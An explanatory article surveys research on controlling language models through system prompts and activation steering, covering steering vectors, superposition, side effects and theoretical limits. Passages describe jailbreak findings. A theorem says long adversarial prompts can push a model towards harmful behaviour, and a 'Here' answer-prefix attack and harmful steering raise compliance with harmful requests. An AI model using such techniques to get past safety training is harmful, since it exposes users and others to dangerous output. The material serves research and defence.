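# Limits of prompting and activation steering for controlling language models

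## How prompts and steering vectors act on a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They usually also want more specific behavior, such as short answers in a customer-service chat. Retraining the model for each one is expensive, so they use two methods that leave the trained model unchanged. *Prompting* means writing instructions into the text that the model processes. *Activation steering* means adding a chosen list of numbers to the model's internal calculations while it generates an answer.

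Both methods work often enough to be popular, but they are imprecise. The change the developer wanted may not appear, or it may come with unintended changes, some cosmetic and others affecting safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering for traits with no obvious link to refusal could make models more likely to answer harmful requests. The usual explanation is that the model's concepts are "entangled". That word covers several different things, and distinguishing them requires some understanding of what happens inside the model.

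### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers. The list that a model computes for a token at a given layer is an *activation*. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers describe activations in terms of directions, lengths and angles.

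Layers do not overwrite each other's work. Each one adds to what it receives:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

Here h(ℓ) is the activation of one token after layer ℓ, and this running total is the *residual stream*. The attention part of a layer reads the residual stream at the current token and every earlier one, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). So information passes from one token to another only through attention. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream of the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out this step in full. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

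All of this depends on the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Prompts and steering vectors can work without changing them.

### Asking for concise answers with a prompt

A developer who wants concise answers can ask for them in the *system prompt*, the instructions that the developer places before the user's text. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment with three models: GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The neutral system prompt only named the topic of the conversation, and the other version added the sentence "Please be concise in your response."

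Brevity is the *intended behaviour* here. A *side effect* is a change in any other behaviour, wanted or not. Cho and colleagues compared the answers on eleven other styles and found, among other things, that a judge model rated the concise answers as less expert.

What did the extra sentence do? It added a few tokens, and those tokens have activations at every layer. As the model generates its answer, attention at each new token can read them. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, point out that the instruction has no other route into the answer. They also found a neat way to measure its influence. Take an answer that the model wrote under an instruction and run the model over that same answer twice, once with the instruction in front and once without. Then subtract the activations, token by token:

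activation with the instruction = activation without it + Δ

The difference Δ is the instruction's entire effect up to that layer, and it varies widely between tokens. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted the small model Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic (to flatter the user or agree too readily), Δ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An instruction to be concise presumably has the most effect where a sentence could either end or continue, though this is a guess.

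### Asking for the same thing with a vector

A developer who steers a model prepares a vector beforehand from examples that have the trait and examples that lack it, instead of writing an instruction. Cho and colleagues built vectors for their styles from multiple-choice questions. A question for the conciseness vector contains a user's message, a concise answer as choice A, an ordinary answer as choice B, and a request to pick the concise one. The experimenter runs the model on this text twice, filling in "A" the first time and "B" the second, and records the activation near the end of each run.

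Next comes a subtraction. If p is a question, y⁺ the choice that shows the trait and y⁻ the choice that does not, then over n questions

v = (1/n) · Σ [h(p, y⁺) − h(p, y⁻)]

This *difference of means* is the average activation with the trait minus the average activation without it. Whatever the two averages share should cancel, leaving a direction that represents the trait. The version that uses many pairs is called Contrastive Activation Addition. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that an older method, Activation Addition, uses a single pair.

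The developer then adds the result to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the *steering vector* and α is the *steering strength*. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. The choices of layer and strength both matter a good deal. To choose the layer, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for the range of layers at which steering reliably shifted the intended behaviour and took one near the centre, which was layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B and layer 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering has no effect if the strength is too small and produces gibberish if it is too large, so they first measured how far they could turn α in each direction before the output became incoherent.

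Steering strengths from different papers are not comparable because the papers scale the vector differently. Ong and colleagues scale v to length one and multiply it by a factor that evens out the differences between layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the added vector to the length of each token's activation. Li and colleagues use the raw difference of means, with multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5.

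Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token where it is applied, whether or not brevity is relevant there. Heyman and Vandeputte show that a prompt would reduce to this kind of steering if its effect lay along a single direction and were equally large at every token. The uneven Δ rules out the second condition. A steering vector for conciseness is therefore a cruder intervention than the sentence "Please be concise", even if its direction is exactly right. Its advantages are that a developer can adjust its strength gradually and combine it with a prompt.

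### Other ways to intervene on activations

*Directional ablation* removes something instead of adding it. If u is a direction of length one, the operation is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

where h·u measures how far the activation extends along u. Afterwards nothing is left along that direction. Its best-known use concerns the *refusal direction*, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Li and colleagues treat it as a proxy for the model's tendency to refuse. The same formula can also clean a steering vector, by removing the part of it that lies along some unwanted direction.

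A developer can also find the vector by *gradient descent*, which starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them little by little, for example until the desired answers become likely or the steered activations match those that a prompt would produce. Heyman and Vandeputte tried both targets. The resulting vectors can be quite unlike a difference of means. In one task of *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a trained vector made a model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as a name for London. Such vectors had a very low *cosine similarity* with the simple difference vector. (Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.) Vectors from repeated training runs did not agree well with each other either. Apparently quite different directions can have the same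 effect, so one should be wary of calling any of them "the" direction for a trait.

*Sparse autoencoders* find directions without a list of traits chosen in advance. They are small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, so that each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions. Someone then names each direction after inspecting the texts on which it is active. To steer the model, one adds a multiple of a direction or holds its value at a fixed level. In a well-known example, turning up a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model's answers drift towards the bridge. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that such a dictionary can split one concept into several entries, so the names are provisional.

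### Why a direction might stand for a trait

All these methods lean on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Written out, it holds that an activation is approximately a sum

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

where each w is the direction of a concept and each ρ(x) measures how strongly the text x shows that concept. If this is right, adding αw₁ raises the first concept and leaves the other terms of the sum alone.

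*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept the network uses has a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and test data for every claim. They also point out that a concept may be *readable* from the activations, meaning that a simple linear formula can recover it, even if the model doesn't use it there. Steering tests whether the model uses the concept, because researchers change the activation and observe the output.

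A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to each other, but a model may well have to represent many more concepts than that. In *superposition*, a model stores more concepts than the space has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine similarity of −½. If only one concept is present, with value t, then measuring along its own direction gives t, and measuring along either of the others gives −t/2. A network that sets negative values to zero recovers all three concepts' values exactly. But if all three concepts are present equally, their vectors sum to zero, and the activation is the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

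When three concept directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, adding α along one lowers the measurement along each of the other two by α/2. This does no harm if those two concepts were absent, because the network discards the negative values, but a concept that was present now registers as weaker than it is. No other arrangement of three directions in a plane removes this interference. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, total at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in a plane, that minimum is 1.5, which the 120-degree arrangement meets exactly.

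A nonzero cosine similarity between the directions that store two concepts does not prove that steering one will disturb the other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the direction along which a model stores a concept from the direction along which the next layer reads it. The stored directions for "cat" and "happy" may overlap while the reading direction for "happy" is orthogonal to the stored direction for "cat". Adding "cat" then leaves the reading of "happy" unchanged. This cannot work perfectly for every pair once there are more concepts than dimensions.

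### Four things called entanglement

When a model that a developer has steered towards brevity also seems less expert, at least four different things could be going on.

The simplest explanation is that the directions overlap in the model's representations, as in the plane. Even a perfectly accurate vector for brevity may point partly away from the direction the model uses to represent expertise.

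A second possible cause is the choice of examples. If the concise answers used to build the vector were also more casual, the average difference contains casualness as well as brevity, and steering adds both. Xenos and colleagues deliberately produced this failure. For ten concepts, they used a method closely related to the difference of means to build vectors from two sets of examples, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single cluster of topics. With the skewed examples, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the overrepresented topic, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that runs to 2. Removing the topic direction from the vector brought the score back up to 0.583.

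Contamination can be easy to overlook. In the multiple-choice format of Cho and colleagues, the styled answer is always choice A, so the average difference also contains whatever separates the letter A from the letter B. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a logic task. When the correct label was "contradiction", wrong answers were almost always "entailment", so a vector built from successes and failures on those items would mostly capture a preference between the two labels. Swapping the labels in half of the examples might fix this, but it would not separate directions that overlap inside the model.

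Ong and colleagues inject their vector into Gemma-3-4B at layer 16 and read its effects at layer 20. Between those layers, attention and feed-forward updates compute with the altered residual stream, and they may turn a push towards one trait into a push towards another, even if the two directions were unrelated at the point of injection. One result suggests that something like this happens. Steering the model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted effects with opposite signs.

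The last possible cause is the training text, where some traits tend to occur together. If expert answers tend to be long, a model that has learned this pattern well will give less expert answers when it gives short ones. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the model's internal geometry or the examples. The link between length and expertise is also partly logical, because forty words have less room for detail than four hundred. This entanglement affects prompts as much as vectors, and Cho and colleagues suspect that it causes the side effects of their prompts.

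These explanations can all be true at once, and one may cause another. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that correlations in the data shape how a network arranges its directions. If so, traits that go together in text could end up with overlapping representations. But evidence for one explanation is not necessarily evidence for another. An experimenter can show that behaviours are entangled, meaning that changing one changes another, by scoring the model's answers, but those scores alone can't establish that representations are entangled, because that is a claim about the inside of the model.

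### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical models, such as the three arrows in a plane, show what follows from stated assumptions, but it is often unknown whether a real language model meets those assumptions.

Controlled experiments on prompts change one sentence and keep the rest fixed, so they can show that the sentence changed the answers, but they reveal little about why. Their results also depend heavily on how the answers are scored, which is now usually done by an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates another model's output. Cho and colleagues had Qwen3-8B choose the more expert of two answers and did not allow ties. If Qwen3-8B rates answers as more expert just because they are longer, part of the measured side effect is a scoring error. Their dialogues were also synthetic and only one reply long, so real users might notice a smaller or larger side effect.

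Steering vectors let an experimenter change a model's activations directly. The experimenter can add random vectors as a control, or remove the part of a vector that overlaps with another direction and see whether a side effect goes away. Li and colleagues did the second of these with the refusal direction. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a concept in six levels, from "some method can detect it in the activations" up to "this account of the computation predicts results it was never fitted to". Successful steering supports a claim just below the top level, that intervening on the concept changes behaviour through the route the researchers claim. It does not show that the model has more concepts than dimensions. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so most published experiments use small models with public weights. The models Ong and colleagues used have between 4 and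 12 billion parameters.

Tests that compare prompting and steering on the same tasks are the most direct guide for a developer choosing between them, but the ranking can depend on how carefully the researchers tuned each method. Simulated agent tasks, which give a model tools and a fictional job, can show that a model is capable of breaking an explicit rule. It is harder to infer how often the model would do so in ordinary use, since researchers design many of these situations to encourage violations. Observations of deployed chatbots involve real users and consequences, but a company may change the prompt, the model and the filters in the same week, and outsiders seldom learn which change mattered.

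## What mathematical models predict about control and its costs

Suppose a model represents formality and expertise along two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3, and a later layer measures each trait by how far the activation extends along its direction. If a developer adds a vector of length 8 along the formality direction, the expertise reading also rises by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. This shift will probably go unnoticed if the expertise reading normally varies by 20 from one text to the next, but if it normally varies by 2, almost every text will now register as unusually expert.

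Most pairs of directions overlap much less than this. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n, positive or negative. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of about eight billion parameters, that is 1/64, so the push of 8 moves an unrelated reading by only 0.125. But these shifts add up if a model has many readings. With 100,000 readings, the squared shifts total about 1,560, compared with 64 for the square of the push. Choosing the directions to minimize overlap would hardly reduce this total, because the lower bound on squared overlaps from the previous section implies that 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of at least 1/65.

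These small shifts do little harm if they are unrelated. When a later step adds up 10,000 readings whose shifts have random signs, the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 12.5. If they all had the same sign, the total would be 1,250. The harm from steering therefore depends on how random the overlaps are, and we have no good reason to expect a trained model to arrange related traits at random. Overlap is also a poor guide on its own, since Ong and colleagues found that similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the coupling between behaviours.

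### Why moderate steering can pay

Predicting how shifted readings change a language model's answers requires a mathematical model of how the final activation determines the choice of words. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to prove one theorem about the benefit of steering and one about its drawback.

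The benefit is a behaviour score. Label every possible answer +1 if it is well behaved and −1 if it is not. The score B is the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one, so it runs from −1 to 1. The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that steering with strength α moves the model's final activation by a distance proportional to α, say λα. The other is that this movement separates good answers from bad ones: it raises the numerical score of every good answer, relative to every bad one, by at least Δ per unit of distance. Since a language model turns differences between scores into odds by an exponential, steering multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least e^(Δλα). Written in terms of B, this becomes

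B(α) ≥ tanh(kα + artanh B₀), with k = Δλ/2

where B₀ is the score without steering, tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and artanh is its inverse. (The published theorem has k = Δλ, but its proof arrives at half of that.) The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so alignment rises about linearly with strength until it nears the top.

The cost is a loss of helpfulness, which Wolf and colleagues define as the probability P of the correct answer to a question that has nothing to do with the steered behaviour. They again assume that the final activation moves in proportion to α, but here the movement has no preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. It adds random noise to the scores of the leading candidates. Some wrong answers gain on the correct one and others fall behind. For small pushes the gains and losses roughly cancel on average, but a wrong answer can lose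 no more than all of its probability, while the odds of one that gains grow exponentially. The wrong answers therefore win on balance, and the effect starts with the square of the strength:

P(α) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · q · (1 + c²α²/2)]

Here P₀ is the helpfulness without steering, c measures how strong the noise is, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how loose the bound is. With T leading candidates, the bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for ten candidates and 50% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

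Suppose a model gives good answers 25% of the time (B₀ = −0.5) and answers 80% of unrelated questions correctly. To illustrate the trade-off, let k = 1, c = 0.5 and q = 1.

| Steering strength | Behaviour score, at least | Share of good answers, at least | Helpfulness, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 71% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 0.57 |

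Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 1 raises the behaviour score by 0.92 and lowers the ceiling on helpfulness by 0.02. Increasing it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10 to the score, because the score is already near its maximum, and lowers the ceiling by 0.16. With still stronger steering, the model's answers approach random guessing, and its average accuracy on four-option questions falls towards 25%.

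Wolf and colleagues tested both curves on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base version, which had no safety training, towards harmless and non-racist answers, and steered the chat version in the opposite direction. Behaviour scores followed an S-curve, with k between 0.5 and 3. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about law, genetics and computer science fell roughly as a parabola, with c between 0.33 and 0.66, and coding ability also peaked near zero steering strength. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive while keeping most of the accuracy.

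These fits are weaker evidence than they look, because an S-curve and a parabola with adjustable constants can match many different datasets. When the researchers estimated the alignment constant directly from the activations, they got 0.1 to 0.4, several times smaller than the fitted values. They attributed the gap to estimating the constant over the whole range of steering strengths, when most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower range. In the tests with harmful requests, the model also always chose its most likely next token, so its response to each request switched between refusal and compliance at a single strength. The smooth curve came from averaging 100 requests that switched at different strengths.

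An upper bound on helpfulness can show that strong steering must reduce helpfulness, but it can't show that moderate steering reduces it only slightly, since the true value might be far below the bound. The evidence for that second claim comes from measurements. Where q is below 1, the bound starts above the unsteered value, so the theorem allows for small improvements. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found some at low steering strengths, although side effects generally grew with the intended effect.

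The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that steering's side effects are random noise. Wolf and colleagues tested this by measuring how steering changed the scores of the ten leading candidates relative to the correct answer, and the changes followed a bell curve. Randomness is plausible for a question about medical genetics, because there is no obvious reason why a vector for racism would favour one gene over another. It is much less plausible for flattery or refusal, and measured side effects on behaviours like these are structured enough to forecast. So the theorem reasonably describes how steering gradually reduces general accuracy, but it can't predict which safety-relevant behaviour will change, or in which direction.

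### Why strong steering narrows the output

Steering can damage a model's text even if no two concepts overlap. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied a simplified language model that has perfectly learned the probabilities in its training data and in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. Steering this model with a difference of means multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here α is the steering strength, and M measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more common the token is after texts with the trait than after texts without it. The formula does not include the angles between directions.

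Suppose a developer steers a chatbot towards formality, and its possible greetings are "Hey" (M = 0), "Hello" (M = 1) and "Greetings" (M = 2), with starting probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%. "Hello" rises to 37% at strength 1 and 51% at strength 2. At strength 4 it falls to 25%, because "Greetings" has risen to 73%. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the whole distribution, and steering keeps raising that average. Except for the tokens with the highest and lowest M, every token's probability rises to a peak and then falls.

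Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering strength increases, the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak before those of tokens inside it. This leaves a "sweet spot", a range of strengths at which the model favours the target concept but still spreads probability over many words. At higher strengths, probability concentrates on the few tokens with the highest M, which may explain some of the repetitive text that strong steering produces. The peaks also vary by prompt, so a fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

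The predicted patterns appeared in eleven language models, from a small GPT-style network to modern ones. The theory fits some traits better than others. Formality corresponds fairly well to a set of words, but honesty doesn't, because a model can lie with the same vocabulary it uses to tell the truth.

### Why a good system prompt is not a guarantee

Prompts have no dial like α, so the mathematics takes a different form. In an earlier paper from the same group as the steering theorems, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, described a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component P₊ and a badly behaved component P₋:

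P = wP₋ + (1 − w)P₊

The weight w of the bad component may be tiny. But a prompt changes the weights, since the model takes the text so far as a clue to what kind of text it is continuing. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s,

odds of the bad component = w/(1 − w) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The main assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable, meaning that each additional sentence in the style of the bad component raises the logarithm of these odds by at least a fixed amount β on average, however long the prompt already is. A long enough prompt can then make the model behave almost exactly like its bad component, provided that w is not zero. If w is one in a million and β is 1, about 14 such sentences bring the odds to even. If safety training cut w to one in a billion, an attacker would need only about seven more.

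A protective system prompt lowers the starting odds, so the attacker needs a longer text, but the attack still succeeds. This result additionally assumes a limit on how much the evidence varies between sentences. The paper also proves that an attacker can spread the attack over several turns of a conversation, and that generating several answers and keeping the best one does not guarantee good behaviour either.

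It is safe to assume that a model can be written as a mixture, because any probability distribution can be split into a better and a worse part. The stronger assumption is that a longer prompt can always add more evidence for the bad component. A model has a limited context window, and safety training might teach it to give less weight to a long run of bad examples. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the attack or the answer. Wolf and colleagues built attacks using the method in their proof and found that LLaMA models moved towards the bad component as the prompt grew. So the theorem describes a real weakness, but ordinary users won't necessarily run into it.

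The group's steering theorem implies the opposite, that a large enough α produces a good answer to any prompt, however hostile. This holds only if steering still separates good answers from bad ones after the hostile prompt, and it can greatly reduce helpfulness. In the worked example, an attack has reduced the share of good answers to one in a thousand. Steering at strength 4 then guarantees a share of only about 75%, and helpfulness at that strength is at most 0.57.

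### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to bring a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. Whether some prompt can make a language model produce a given output is the same kind of question, and Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treated it that way in *What's the Magic Word?*. For a fixed piece of text, they defined the *reachable set* as all the outputs that the model would produce when some prompt is put before that text.

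Bhargava and colleagues then had a computer search for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a model produce a chosen next token after passages from Wikipedia. For three models of that time, including Falcon-7b, the search succeeded for the true next word at least 97% of the time and for the 75 likeliest words at least 85% of the time. With targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. These figures are lower limits, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. They also proved an upper limit for a single attention layer. If the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it, and the amount a prompt can correct grows in proportion to k.

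A prompt that a computer finds by trial and error may well be gibberish, so a large reachable set is of little use to a developer who has to write instructions in English. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied the more practical question of whether a model can produce a property from any starting point in a conversation when a user simply asks for it. They call a value *controllable* if it is reachable from nearly all starting texts (90% in their experiments).

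One method for estimating the controllable set starts by sampling many requests from one starting text and recording which values come out. If a value turns up with probability p on each try, the chance of missing it in m tries is (1 − p)^m. With N possible values, each at least that likely, the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. For ten values that each turn up at least 5% of the time, 104 tries bring this risk below 5%. The experimenter then repeats the procedure from many starting texts and keeps only the values that came out from every one. The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing how the model works internally, but it applies only to the kinds of request and starting text that the experimenter sampled.

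In one task, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and told the model after each attempt whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target after feedback. The researchers had checked by hand that the requested values were reachable with some prompt, so the plain requests failed to produce levels of formality that other prompts could.

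A model's success at controlling one property did not reliably predict its success at controlling another. Asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%, often falling back on stock sentences about a cat on a mat. Yet Qwen3-4B was perfect at producing an even or odd number on request, while Gemma3-4B was not fully controllable on that task. Gemma3-4B did best at producing strings of one to ten characters, covering 80% of the lengths.

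A model could also cover the whole range without following requests, for example by giving formal stories to people who asked for informal ones, and the reverse. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range and followed requests more closely, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 if requests and results were drawn independently at random. Cheng and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may well do better on these tasks.

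*GenCtrl* measures the intended behaviour but not side effects, though the same mathematics would apply to several properties at once. A developer who wants short answers without losing expertise or caution needs to control length, expertise and caution together. With ten levels for each property, there are up to 1,000 combinations to check, and the number of samples needed grows slightly faster than the number of combinations. This may be partly why researchers usually test for side effects one at a time.

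### Steered activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering produces activations that do not correspond to any prompt. This matters because developers sometimes treat steering as a quick way to find out what a prompt could do. If a small push makes a model answer dangerous requests, a clever user might still get the same answers with a prompt, but the activations would be different.

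The proof starts from the fact that there are only countably many prompts, since each is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, whereas activations are points in a continuous space. Prompts can therefore produce only countably many points in that space, and a prompt can reproduce a steered activation only if that activation is exactly one of them.

To show that no prompt reproduces the steered activation, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between that activation and the one a given prompt produces. For common architectures, this distance is a *real-analytic* function of the model's weights, a special kind of smooth function of which polynomials are the simplest example. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so a number picked at random will almost surely miss them. Likewise, if some choice of weights makes the distance nonzero, randomly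 initialised weights have probability zero of making it zero. Earlier work by other researchers had shown that ordinary training preserves this kind of property. Since there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them reproduces the steered activation is also zero.

The argument also applies to a difference of means. The developer computes this vector from the model rather than drawing it at random, but it is still a real-analytic function of the weights. A developer can construct a vector that makes the steered activation match the one a given prompt produces at one token, but the two activations almost surely differ at the next token.

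The researchers also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with about one billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they forced it to choose the nearest token at each step, it mostly returned the original prompt, which the model answered as it would without steering.

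A prompt may still be able to produce the same *text* as a steered model. The theorem rules out exact matches between activations, but many different activations lead to the same words. If one activation gives the word "Here" a probability of 70% and another gives it 71%, a model that picks the most likely token writes "Here" in both cases. The proof also doesn't settle whether a prompt can produce an activation very close to a steered one. It assumes infinitely precise numbers, whereas computers round them, but the pattern held when the researchers tested a heavily rounded model.

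In their own experiments, prompts produced behaviour similar to that produced by steering, but with different activations. After 32 to 64 examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, Llama-3.2-1B began to answer them too, while its activations moved further away from the steered ones. A simpler attack, making the model begin its answer with the word "Here", raised the harmful compliance rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 4% to 93% on 572 harmful requests, close to the 99% that steering achieved. The scoring was crude because it only searched the answers for certain phrases. This attack is also not quite an ordinary prompt, since many chat services do not let users write the start of the model's answer.

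Unlike the other models, a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against attacks on its activations never complied under the "Here" attack but complied 91% of the time under steering. Developers therefore have to test prompts and steering separately. A model that resists prompts may still be unsafe if its weights are public, and users may not be able to reproduce a successful steering attack with text.

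### Prompts as evidence, steering as prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put both methods into one formula. Like the mixture theorem for prompts, it treats a language model as if it were weighing up hypotheses about the text. Suppose the hypothesis is that the assistant has a psychopathic personality. The model starts with a prior belief, usually a low one. Each example in the prompt of the assistant answering in character is evidence for the hypothesis, and steering shifts the prior:

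log-odds of the behaviour = b + aα + gN^s

Here b is the prior without steering, N is the number of examples, α is the steering strength, and a and g are the weights on steering and examples, respectively. The exponent s is below 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones.

The formula predicts sudden changes in behaviour. One example, with b = −8, g = 1 and s = ½, compares a model without steering to one whose steering adds 2 to the log-odds.

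| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| 16 | 2% | 12% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% |

The log-odds rise smoothly down the table, but the probability stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. Steering moves the tipping point from 64 examples to 36. With 36 examples in the prompt, the steering vector raises the probability from 12% to 50%, but a developer who tested it with no examples would conclude that it did almost nothing.

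Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of yes-or-no questions, three about dark personality traits and two about nihilistic beliefs. They fitted the constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98, and the predicted tipping points were nearly as accurate. Accurate predictions at new steering strengths support the formula much more strongly than a close fit to the data used to set the constants. Results were similar for two other models of similar size.

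However, the formula fails at large steering strengths and for some vectors that don't act linearly at any strength, and steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. The formula describes average answers to yes-or-no questions and counts worked examples as evidence. System prompts normally contain instructions instead, and the formula gives no way to calculate how many examples an instruction such as "Please be concise" is equivalent to.

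Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples can't be the same mechanism, since they lead to different activations. This difference is compatible with the formula if the formula only describes behaviour, because different activations can produce the same odds of a "yes". The formula may also hold as a claim about what happens inside the model. Sixty-four examples change the topic, the format and much else as well as the willingness to answer, so the total distance from the steered activation could grow even if both methods moved the model equally far along the direction for willingness. Measuring movement along that direction would be a better test.

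Bigelow and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the directions of different concepts hardly overlap and dropping the terms for overlap. With those terms restored, the formula predicts that steering one trait can also change other behaviours. Suppose it shifts the log-odds of another behaviour by 2.4, as in the calculation at the start of this section. That multiplies the behaviour's odds by 11. If the behaviour started at 0.03%, it would still appear in fewer than one answer in 200, and a test with short prompts would probably miss it. But with the constants in the table, a conversation would need only about 31 examples for the behaviour to appear half the time, down from 64 without steering. The experiments measured only the behaviour that each vector targeted, so they did not test this prediction.

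## Experiments on prompts and their side effects

Developers usually describe the style they want from a chatbot in a word or two. Cho and colleagues reviewed 127 papers on conversational agents, published between 2023 and mid-2025, and extracted the style words from the prompts of 342 agents. Just over half of the agents had a single style word. "Helpful" was the most common, followed by "empathetic", with "concise" and "friendly" tied for third. After dropping rare words and merging near-synonyms such as "concise" and "short", they had twelve styles: concise, efficient, detailed, expert, helpful, impartial, polite, friendly, empathetic, engaging, curious and outgoing. A developer who picks one of them presumably wants the other eleven to stay the same.

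### What one adjective changes

To test this, Cho and colleagues took 200 opening messages. Half were practical requests to chatbots, such as "how do I get rid of mosquitos?", and half were everyday remarks, such as asking whether a seat is taken. For each message, a model wrote five answers in each style and one neutral answer. The judge, Qwen3-8B, then compared a styled answer with the neutral one and picked which was more expert, more polite, or more of whichever style was being scored. The *win rate* is the share of these comparisons that the styled answer won, so 50% means the instruction made no difference. Twelve instructions scored on twelve styles give a table of 144 win rates.

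Asking for a style generally raised the win rate for that style, but it also changed many of the other win rates. Averaged over the three models, answers to prompts with "Please be concise" beat the neutral answer on expertise only 25.6% of the time and on helpfulness only 23.2%. Asking for efficient answers lowered these two win rates less, but both were still below 40%. Asking for helpful answers made them both more efficient (59% win rate) and more detailed (63%), although one might expect those two qualities to conflict.

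Some pairs of styles affected each other in opposite ways. Asking for expertise made answers more efficient, with a win rate of 66%, but asking for efficiency made them less expert. Asking for empathy raised impartiality to 57.6%, but asking for impartiality lowered empathy to 40.1%.

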